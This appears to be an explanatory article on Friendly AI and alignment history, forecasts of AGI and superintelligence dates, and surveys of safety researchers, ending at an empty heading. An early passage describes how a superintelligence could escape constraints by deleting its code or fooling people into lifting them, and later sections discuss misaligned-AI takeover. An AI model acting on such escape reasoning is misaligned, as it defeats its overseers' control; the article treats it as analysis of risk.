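# Friendly AI and the expected date of superintelligence: what safety researchers forecast, and what can be done before then

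## What Friendly AI is, and what a timeline for superintelligence means

Friendly AI is superintelligent AI whose designers have given it goals that are good for humanity. The phrase is also the older name for the aim of what researchers now call alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in 2001 at the Singularity Institute, a California nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Much of the early writing put superintelligence decades away and treated the rules for existing machines as a separate topic. Whether that picture still holds depends largely on when superintelligence arrives, and forecasts of that date are easy to misread. People confuse different levels of AI, and they treat one number from a wide range of possibilities as the whole forecast.

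### From Friendly AI to alignment

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition leaves the mechanism open. Yudkowsky meant that the machine should act in ways a person would roughly call friendly, not that engineers should copy human friendship instincts into it. Which actions are friendly depends on the system's job. A perfectly Friendly system controlling traffic would send cars to whichever side of the road leads to fewer accidents. If the same system controlled all the matter in a solar system, it would do whatever is friendly in that role.

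Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because such methods might work very well for a while but would "fail utterly in the long term". He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* explains that a constraint pits human design skill against a superintelligence, which could delete the code that constrains it, build new machines without that code, or fool people into lifting the constraint. The remaining option is to work on the AI's goals.

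In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) reached the same conclusion by a different argument. They argued that almost any final goal, even settling a mathematical conjecture, gives a powerful system a reason to take the resources people live on, so its goals have to include what people care about. They did not want designers to fix present-day values in the machine permanently, because slavery might have become permanent if the ancient Greeks had done so. They mentioned one proposal for an algorithm that would work out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser.

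Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for the field of study, for an AI built to a Friendly design, and for an AI that happens to be Friendly at the moment. An AI can have a Friendly design that fails, or behave well for a time without one. Here the term means a superintelligent AI built to a Friendly design.

MIRI switched from the term "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" in the autumn of 2014. A member of the institute recalled in the forum thread *When was the term "AI alignment" coined?* that drafts of its research agenda still used the old term on 23 October and had the new one by 20 November. MIRI announced the finished agenda on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which is close to what "Friendly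 AI" meant. The reference entry *AI alignment* lists "Friendly AI" as another term for the same research problem.

It is unclear who chose the word "alignment". The MIRI member remembered the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggesting it, but another participant in the thread asked Russell, who denied naming the problem. A separate history, *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*, traces the word to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay Russell published in November 2014. MIRI left out "value" because it did not want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. The shorter term then spread through blogs and newsletters, and Wikipedia's editors adopted it in April 2020.

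Its meaning had also narrowed by 2016, when Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* how to keep a system's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators". An AI that faithfully carries out a dictator's plans is aligned in this sense but isn't Friendly, because the operator's interests conflict with humanity's. The narrower sense is more useful for present-day systems, so alignment here means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Friendly AI also requires those goals to be good, so a forecast of when alignment research will succeed is not quite a forecast of when Friendly AI will be possible.

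### AGI, superintelligence and the stretch between them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is loosely defined as AI that can do nearly all human work, or nearly all knowledge work, as well as people. Forecasters use different, more specific definitions, several of which Toby Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, collects in *Broad timelines*. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, forecasts the full automation of remote work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel means an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar role. Ord prefers to define the threshold by AI's consequences, as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. These milestones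 may be reached years apart.

The label "AGI" can also refer to a higher standard than it suggests. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses it for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a milestone called TED-AI in the group's model. A system could do most office jobs competently and still fall well short of that.

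Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. From the valley, hikers can clearly see the cloud and the summit above it. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually, and nobody can say which step took them into the cloud. He thinks the comparison already applies. An article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that current AI counts as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher, but he concedes that the matter is debatable.

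Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition, which MIRI adopted, includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Yudkowsky distinguished a weak form, which thinks like a human but enormously faster, from a strong form, which surpasses humans much as humans surpass chimpanzees.

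Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The main reason to expect a fast one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design a still better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. Muehlhauser and Bostrom suggested that an AI might only need to match people at AI design to start this process, because each improvement would also make it better at making further improvements. They gave "computing overhang" as a second reason takeoff could be fast. If the software for general intelligence comes late, cheap hardware will be plentiful by then, and developers could run many copies at once.

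How fast this would go is an open question. Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" to mean reaching superintelligence within days or hours. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord contrasts that older picture of a single program rewriting its own source code with the loop now under way, in which thousands of researchers and AI systems work together and AI takes over coding and simple experiments first. Coding may not be what limits research, since someone must still choose the experiments, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new architectures. Even if AI took over all of those tasks, progress might level off as complexity rose. Ord still considers an intelligence explosion credible but not probable.

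The date of AGI does not determine the date of superintelligence. Two people can agree that AGI will arrive in 2030 but differ by a decade about superintelligence, if one expects a takeoff of one year and the other expects eleven. The date of superintelligence also does not determine when the economy will change. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who lacks practical experience, relationships and trust, and he estimates that it would take six months to 20 years before it could do senior jobs, depending on the job.

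### A timeline is a distribution

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a defined level of AI arrives, rather than a single year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that it has arrived. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which the forecaster gives a 10% and a 90% chance, and the span between them is the 80% interval. The mode is the most likely year, and the mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability.

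The mode, median and mean of a symmetrical, single-peaked distribution are the same. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are rarely symmetrical, because it cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive very late. The following invented forecast for superintelligence, made at the end of 2026, consists of a hundred equally likely futures.

| Year of arrival | Futures out of 100 | Running total |
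|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 | 5 |
| 2028 | 15 | 20 |
| 2029 | 10 | 30 |
| 2030 | 7 | 37 |
| 2031 | 5 | 42 |
| 2032 | 4 | 46 |
| 2033 | 3 | 49 |
| 2034 | 3 | 52 |
| 2035–2044 | 16 | 68 |
| 2045–2064 | 14 | 82 |
| 2065–2104 | 10 | 92 |
| 2105–2204 | 8 | 100 |

The most likely year is 2028, but superintelligence arrives by the end of that year in only 20 of the hundred futures. The median is 2034, the first year by which more than half of the futures have superintelligence. The mean is about 24 years after 2026, or 2050, if arrivals are spread evenly within each of the longer periods. By then, superintelligence has arrived in 72 of the futures. The 10th percentile is 2028 and the 90th is 2096.

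The mean is so late because of a few very slow futures. The slowest eight account for about ten of the 24 years. If superintelligence arrived another century later in those eight, the mean would move to 2058, but the median and the most likely year would stay the same. If even one of them never produced superintelligence, the mean would be infinite. This is a good reason for forecasters to report medians and percentiles.

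Real forecasts have much the same shape. Ord reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In early 2026 its most likely year was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects to summarising this as "4 years", since almost everyone would take that to mean between three and five. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed part of the long tail to an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and human labour, which spreads later progress over more years.

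Confusing these numbers has already led to false news reports. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*, had compared its old most likely year with a newer median and reported the difference as a change in its forecast. With the invented forecast, someone who quotes 2028 one month and 2034 the next appears to have moved by six years without changing any probabilities.

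A forecast also depends on an assumption about what people will do. The AI Futures Project had been vague about this. Its supplementary materials implied that its dates allowed for non-technical delays, while some of its forecasters assumed none. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* clarifies that the project's dates now describe what happens if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Ord lists forecasting when something could happen, instead of when it will, as a common mistake about timelines. To illustrate the difference, suppose the table above assumes no slowdown, and its maker sees a 30% chance that governments delay superintelligence by ten years, whatever its date would otherwise have been. The median then moves from 2034 to 2039, but the most likely year is still 2028.

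### The claim in three premises

The traditional view of Friendly AI as a long-term solution comes down to three premises, and the sections that follow test each of them.

1. Superintelligence is far off.
2. Present-day policy, meaning law, regulation and company rules for AI that exists now or will within a few years, is a separate job from making superintelligence friendly.
3. Something other than Friendly AI must carry the interim, the period between now and the arrival of superintelligence.

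In its early *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, MIRI asked why anyone should start work if smarter-than-human AI was "likely to be decades away", and answered that aligned systems have theoretical prerequisites that misaligned ones lack. Two years after its first agenda, MIRI still argued that useful work was possible even if such AI was 50 or 100 years away. Its case did not rely on a long wait, because it was fairly agnostic about dates and warned that clear signs of general AI might appear only when it was too late to begin. "Far off" is also imprecise without probabilities. In the invented forecast, superintelligence is more likely than not to be over seven years away, but it also has a one-in-five chance of arriving within two.

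The second premise appears almost word for word in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, where MIRI wrote that Friendly AI research was about AI that would stay safe after an intelligence explosion and "is not concerned with battlefield robots or machine ethics in general". Yudkowsky had gone further in 2001. The contents list of his policy chapter puts minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign beside selective support.

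The third premise is partly a matter of definition, since a superintelligence with good goals cannot protect anyone before it exists. Research towards one might still be useful earlier, and methods too weak for a superintelligence might be strong enough for the AI systems that come before it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom doubted that confinement could hold a superintelligence, but allowed that it could serve as an extra precaution while developers were building a safe one. How long such stopgaps would be needed depends on the first premise. If superintelligence is close, they would be needed for less time, but there would also be less time to put them in place. The second premise does not depend on dates in the same way, since policy and alignment could be either separate jobs or closely connected whether superintelligence is three years away or fifty.

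## What Friendly AI researchers expected between 2000 and 2022

Friendly AI began as a short-term project. In 2000, Yudkowsky hoped to have a superintelligence within ten years. About a decade later, he expected one by 2060, and the Singularity Institute declined to name a date. Between 2018 and 2022, some forecasters in the field moved their predicted dates earlier by decades.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

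In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described how to reach "the Singularity", by which he meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts below human level and keeps redesigning itself. He set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005. His New Year's Day announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), added the condition that work start soon.

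The target was a deadline, and he said it was not the most likely date. To set it, he estimated when each of several technologies would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He estimated 2020 for AI, about 2010 for molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and 2040 for copying human minds onto computers. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world soon after they became possible, so AI had to arrive about ten years earlier than he estimated. He thought this was plausible because AI was easy to invest in, but that speeding up mind copying by 30 years was basically impossible. His forecast in 2000 was therefore that AI would arrive in 2020.

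A year later, in January 2001, a member of a mailing list recalled that Yudkowsky had first given 2035, then 2025 and now 2008, and asked what the new date relied on. In his reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), Yudkowsky gave a range that still went up to 2020, but he now considered 2025 "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date, mainly because he believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of networked computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power it needed by three or four orders of magnitude. Because neurons run at only about 200 cycles a second, he reasoned that the brain uses its parallel hardware mostly for work that a fast chip could do one step at a time. Nanotechnology had also advanced faster than he expected.

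His last, nontechnical reason was that he had changed the question he was asking. He had been asking how absurd it was to imagine ever collecting a Social Security pension, which calls for a late percentile. He switched to asking when he would need to act if he wanted to do something before the Singularity, which calls for an early one. Part of the move from 2025 to 2008 was therefore a change in which part of the distribution he quoted. Newspaper reports about *AI 2027* showed a similar confusion a quarter of a century later.

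When another list member asked for evidence, Yudkowsky answered that his responsibility was to pick the best argument he could find, peer-reviewed or not, and make his best guess from it. He later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

By 2009 Yudkowsky's range was far wider. In a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Muehlhauser (2013) quotes in *When will AI be created?*, he said it was obvious that people would build a self-improving AI in "one to ten decades". Aaronson agreed that the laws of physics allowed it but thought a few thousand years was a more reasonable estimate. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which MIRI wrote in or after 2011, lists Yudkowsky as expecting the intelligence explosion by 2060. That put him between the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected a profound transformation of human capability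 by 2045, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought an intelligence explosion unlikely this century.

### The institute declines to name a date

The institute was more cautious about dates than its founder. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argued that since nobody knew how to build human-level AI, nobody could be very confident that it would arrive in the next few decades, but nobody could rule it out either. Researchers had repeatedly found the problem harder than they expected, but they now had better algorithms, enormous datasets, more money and faster hardware. Given the stakes, the paper recommended allowing for "medium-term AI development" in safety strategies, without specifying how many years that meant. MIRI wrote more bluntly in its web version of the paper, "We do not forecast any particular time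 when such AI will be developed."

The research they recommended suited a longer wait than the advice did. They wanted work whose benefits would compound over time, such as the theory of AI systems that rewrite themselves while keeping their goals stable, the emulation of human brains, and better forecasting methods. Much of this work would probably have come too late if AI had been ten years away. They expected that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI drew closer. They also doubted that anyone could enforce a restrictive global treaty.

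People at the institute disagreed about timelines. In a forum exchange from around this time, one of them reported that most of the long-standing staff had timelines 15 to 20 years longer than his own. When another participant said that this was not much of a difference, he replied that doom in 15 years was very different from doom in 35. People at the institute also disagreed about who might build AGI. The second participant understood Yudkowsky to think that, for now, anyone competent enough to build it would also realise that Friendliness was a problem. Others seemed to fear that somebody might build it haphazardly, even in the near term.

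In an essay that MIRI published in May 2013, Muehlhauser thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. He believed that these limits constrained his probabilities quite a lot, but they allow almost any median arrival date. Someone could give AI a 60% chance of arriving within five years, or a 60% chance of arriving after 2113, and satisfy both limits.

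Muehlhauser had several reasons for the caution. A race between countries, like the one that followed the launch of Sputnik, could bring the date forward. The end of Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power per dollar), a societal collapse or a growing reluctance to build machines more powerful than people could push it back. Nobody knew which of these would happen, or in what order. Even experts on a narrow question with good data had done badly. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 participants predicted when a program would beat the human world champion. It happened in 1997. One picked that year, 13 picked earlier years, 28 picked later ones and one answered "never". Kurzweil was almost exactly right by extending the trend in chess programs' performance, but Muehlhauser knew of no comparable trend for general intelligence.

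### What the polls found

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, surveyed attendees of its Winter Intelligence conference on 16 January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machine intelligence that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of its being developed, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

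The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. For the 50% date, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the extremes were 2030 and 3050. Two respondents implied that human-level AI would never happen. Asked which milestone would make them expect human-level AI within five years, one respondent suggested an AI that could do AI research at a human level, and another mentioned AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones.

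Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt", because the sample was small and limited to people who had chosen to attend. Such selection can greatly affect results. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never". Muehlhauser pointed out that many of them were students and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness.

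*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a larger poll from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They set a somewhat lower standard for high-level machine intelligence, which an AI would meet once it could do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Respondents also estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching that standard, and within 30 years.

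| Group | Replies | Median date for a 50% chance of high-level AI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
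| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The overall median was 2040 in large part because 42% of the replies came from people at the AGI conferences. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. The AGI group was also far more confident that superintelligence would follow within 30 years, while the most-cited authors gave this no better than even odds. Bostrom and Müller had organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups came, so those respondents knew who was running the survey.

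The poll had no question about when superintelligence would arrive, but its answers imply a date. A forecaster who held all the overall median views and spread the probability evenly between them would have a median date for superintelligence in the late 2060s, more than 50 years after the poll. During these years, a person could expect human-level AI within a working lifetime and still not expect superintelligence until the second half of the century.

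### From gut feeling to biological anchors

There are good reasons to doubt the opinions these polls collected. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, drew on research that found experts do best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback and on problems that break down into parts. Someone predicting the first human-level AI faces a unique event and usually gets no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala recommended models over intuition because simple models often beat the experts who supplied their criteria.

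A forecasting model works only if the remaining obstacle is of a kind people can predict. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when such a problem will be solved. Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that the mathematician David Hilbert had reportedly made such a prediction in the early 1920s. Hilbert expected everyone in his audience to live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, some of them to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none to see a third result about the number √2 raised to the power √2. The actual order was the reverse. Mathematicians proved the third result within a few years and Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and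 the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

Forecasts based on computing power assume that AI will come predictably from enough work and resources, without needing new insights. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware and argued that superhuman AI could arrive within the first third of the 21st century. He also considered where the software would come from, a step that Armstrong and Sotala complained many such forecasters skip.

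Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed the approach much further in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She forecast the arrival of transformative AI. The Cold Takes blog series *Forecasting transformative AI* describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". Her argument had four steps.

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs, as a guide to how large an AI model would need to be.
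2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model. The anchors ranged from what a brain performs while a child grows up to what all of evolution performed, with several estimates based on neural networks in between.
3. Reduce that requirement each year, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation.
4. Project how much computation the largest projects will be able to buy, given falling hardware prices and rising budgets. The chance that transformative AI is possible by a given year is the chance that the requirement is affordable by then.

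Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest. The argument assumes that somebody will find a way to use the computation once it is affordable. There is reason to expect a later date if AI still lacks a fundamental insight, and an earlier one if some method needs less computation than any of the anchors suggests.

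### Is it always twenty years away?

Critics often say that such forecasts always put human-level AI about twenty years away, which is close enough to attract interest but too distant to embarrass the forecaster. Some famous predictions fit this pattern, including two listed in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010.

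Armstrong and Sotala tested the charge on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Singularity Institute researchers had compiled. Of these, 95 gave a date, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and that both resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed. They rejected a rival theory that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

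Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded how someone reached a prediction. In it, "expert authority" seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's reliance on experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Sotala accepted the correction and credited the open data for making it possible.

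Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field. Across all fields, 36% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 22% were for more than 75 years ahead. The figures were 54% and 8% for people working on AGI, and 27% and 23% for other AI researchers. Predictions did cluster 10 to 25 years ahead, most strongly among people trying to build general AI, but almost two-thirds of all predictions fell outside that range.

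The charge also requires the gap to stay constant over time. The research group AI Impacts cleaned up the data in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* and found that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distributions of years remaining. This supports the charge only weakly because, as AI Impacts (2015) noted, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the gap had little time to change. The six earliest predictions were all shorter than the median of 30 years, which had a 1 in 64 chance of happening randomly, so the first forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones.

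The resemblance to failed predictions is also poor evidence. A forecast made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted AI in less than 22 years, so any collection of failed predictions will contain mostly short forecasts and old ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that if failed predictions resemble the full set despite this selection effect, the old and new predictions probably differ.

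The charge applies even less to the people closest to Friendly AI. Kokotajlo's dates come from a history compiled by the AI Futures Project, and his 2018 figure is a rough reconstruction based on the 30% chance he gave at the time to human-level AI by 2040.

| When | Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky | AI at the current rate of progress | 2020 | 20 |
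| 2001 | Yudkowsky | Singularity | 2008 | 7 |
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents | Human-level AI | 2050 | 39 |
| Early 2010s | Yudkowsky | Intelligence explosion | by 2060 | almost 50 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's respondents | High-level AI | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2018 | Kokotajlo | Human-level AI | about 2070 | 52 |
| 2020 (September) | Cotra | Transformative AI | about 2050 | 30 |
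| 2020 (November) | Kokotajlo | "Point of no return" | 2030 | 10 |
| 2022 (August) | Cotra | Transformative AI | about 2040 | 18 |
| 2022 (December) | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 | 5 |

The milestones differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The large ones are hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters always put AI a fixed number of years away. A forecaster who always said twenty years would give a date one year later every year, but Kokotajlo moved his date about 43 years earlier in under five years. Cotra's first median was the same year that the Oxford conference had given nine years before, so the gap had shrunk from 39 years to 30. This doesn't make any of the dates right, and Yudkowsky's date of 2008 was plainly wrong.

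### What "long-term" meant

Forecasts from the 2010s can reasonably be called "long-term". Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion by 2060, and both polls put human-level AI several decades away, with superintelligence later still. The label doesn't fit 2000 and 2001, when Yudkowsky was planning for a single decade.

The institute used the word mainly as a hedge. It refused to give a date, and Muehlhauser warned against confidence in either direction. The hedge rested on a view about difficulty, since the 2010 paper treated AI as a software problem that would need new insight and that faster hardware would not solve. That view was about how hard it is to build AI at all, which is a separate question from how hard it is to make AI Friendly. One forum participant's impression was that Yudkowsky considered AGI very hard and Friendliness an "Impossible Problem" made up of smaller impossible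 ones.

If AI is hard to build, researchers have more time to work on Friendliness, but if Friendliness is the harder problem, they may not have enough, because it will still be a long project when AI is close. The premise that superintelligence is far off depends on AI being hard to build. Forecasters were revising their estimates of that difficulty by 2022, but their new dates gave no reason to think that Friendliness had become easier.

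## What surveys of safety researchers show

By the end of 2022, Kokotajlo and Cotra had shortened their timelines by at least ten years. They specialised in forecasting AI, and others in the field might not have agreed with them, but a survey from February 2026 suggests that many later did. The typical respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. However, the respondents had all accepted invitations to the same event, and most larger groups of AI researchers and forecasters have given much later dates.

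### The February 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting about threats to humanity's survival. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees when they expected AGI, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and which kinds of work needed more resources. They described the attendees as "leaders and key thinkers" on AI safety and existential risk, and published the answers of the 59 who consented.

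The survey defined AGI as an AI system or collection of systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts as automated once people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers, even if no employer has bought one. All 59 respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, and 48 also gave a year for a 25% chance.

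| | 25% chance of AGI | 50% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 2030 | 2033 |
| Mean answer | 2030 | 2034 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028–2031 | 2031–2036 |
| Earliest and latest | 2026 and 2040 | 2027 and 2045 |

About 22% of respondents thought AGI at least as likely as not by 2030, and 73% thought so by 2035. Nobody gave a 50% date after 2045. The table shows how far people's midpoints differ but little about how unsure each person is, so it doesn't establish that they were confident AGI would arrive within twenty years. In January 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. The organisers did not ask for a 75% or 90% date, so the results don't show how much probability attendees put on a very late arrival.

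Several respondents gave later dates because the definition includes manual work. One would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, and expected robots to be the last obstacle. Another thought that more than 10% of roles in 2025, including construction workers, barbers and restaurant servers, needed something like a human body, so AI could not reach the 90% threshold without good robots. AI research doesn't require manual work, so attendees probably expected recursive self-improvement to become possible somewhat before 2033.

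The organisers did not ask about superintelligence, whose date also depends on the speed of takeoff. Superintelligence could even come first under these definitions, if AI far surpassed people at cognitive work while robots that cut hair were still too expensive to replace barbers.

The median respondent put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in eighteen if there were no link. Two attendees who both expected AGI in 2033 could still give very different risk estimates, presumably because they differ on how hard alignment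 is or how well governments will respond.

The organisers also asked whether each area should get more or less effort, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Respondents most clearly favoured more work on stopping people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This area averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Work on making the long-run future better, beyond ensuring survival, averaged +0.51. Work against takeover by misaligned AI, the classic concern of Friendly AI research, averaged −0.14. Almost all of this slight preference for less effort came from people whose 50% date was after 2032, while those with earlier dates leaned towards more effort.

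When respondents could pick up to three sub-fields for significantly more resources, they most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. The question was about where extra resources should go, so the low ranking doesn't mean respondents thought technical research unimportant. One explained that they had answered according to what was most neglected. A critic added that the −2 to +2 scale was ambiguous. Some people may have wanted everything to grow, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and so had to mark something down.

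### Who answered, and who did not

The same critic objected more strongly to the guest list. The critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, recommended memos by some of the most central people in that circle, then polled the guests and presented the results as the views of leaders in the field. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

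One of the organisers accepted that the guests shared an outlook, but thought this was reasonable for an event about existential risk. The organiser also agreed that some popular memos had promoted work against human takeover, but doubted that they had much influence. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them, although the organiser lacked full data on this. The dispute over memos mainly affects the results about resources, while the guest list could also affect the forecast dates.

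A second critic listed five schools of thought outside the circle: MIRI, the campaigners at Pause AI, academic machine learning, researchers who study safety as a social and political problem, and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. It is unclear whether adding the missing people would make the median date earlier or later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. A survey might therefore give dates that are too early if it includes too few academics, or too late if it includes too few company researchers.

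A third objection is that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to work on AI safety, so few of them enter the field. This biases the survey however carefully the organisers choose their guests. Suppose half of all well-informed people expect AGI in 2035 and half in 2060, and the first group is four times as likely to take up safety work. Then 80% of safety researchers will say 2035. People worried about present-day harms who don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and they are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

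Summit attendees gave unusually high estimates of risk. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, who put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% at the 25th percentile, 10% at the median and 25% at the 75th. The median summit attendee would be on the edge of the most worried quarter of those researchers. The comparison is rough because the summit question covered every cause of extinction, including nuclear war.

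Some people join the field because they have looked at the evidence and concluded that AGI is close, so this selection effect does not make the early forecasts wrong. There is also no neutral group to ask instead, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

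Earlier surveys of safety researchers do little to show how their forecast dates have changed. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, the organiser wrote directly to MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI, but asked about risk instead of dates. There are signs that timelines have shortened since February 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported in November that the most extreme fears about rogue superintelligence had moved from perhaps a decade away to the next few years. That month, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Mother Jones also called the community "a small world", so a few prominent people changing their minds could look like a broad shift.

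### What people outside the field expect

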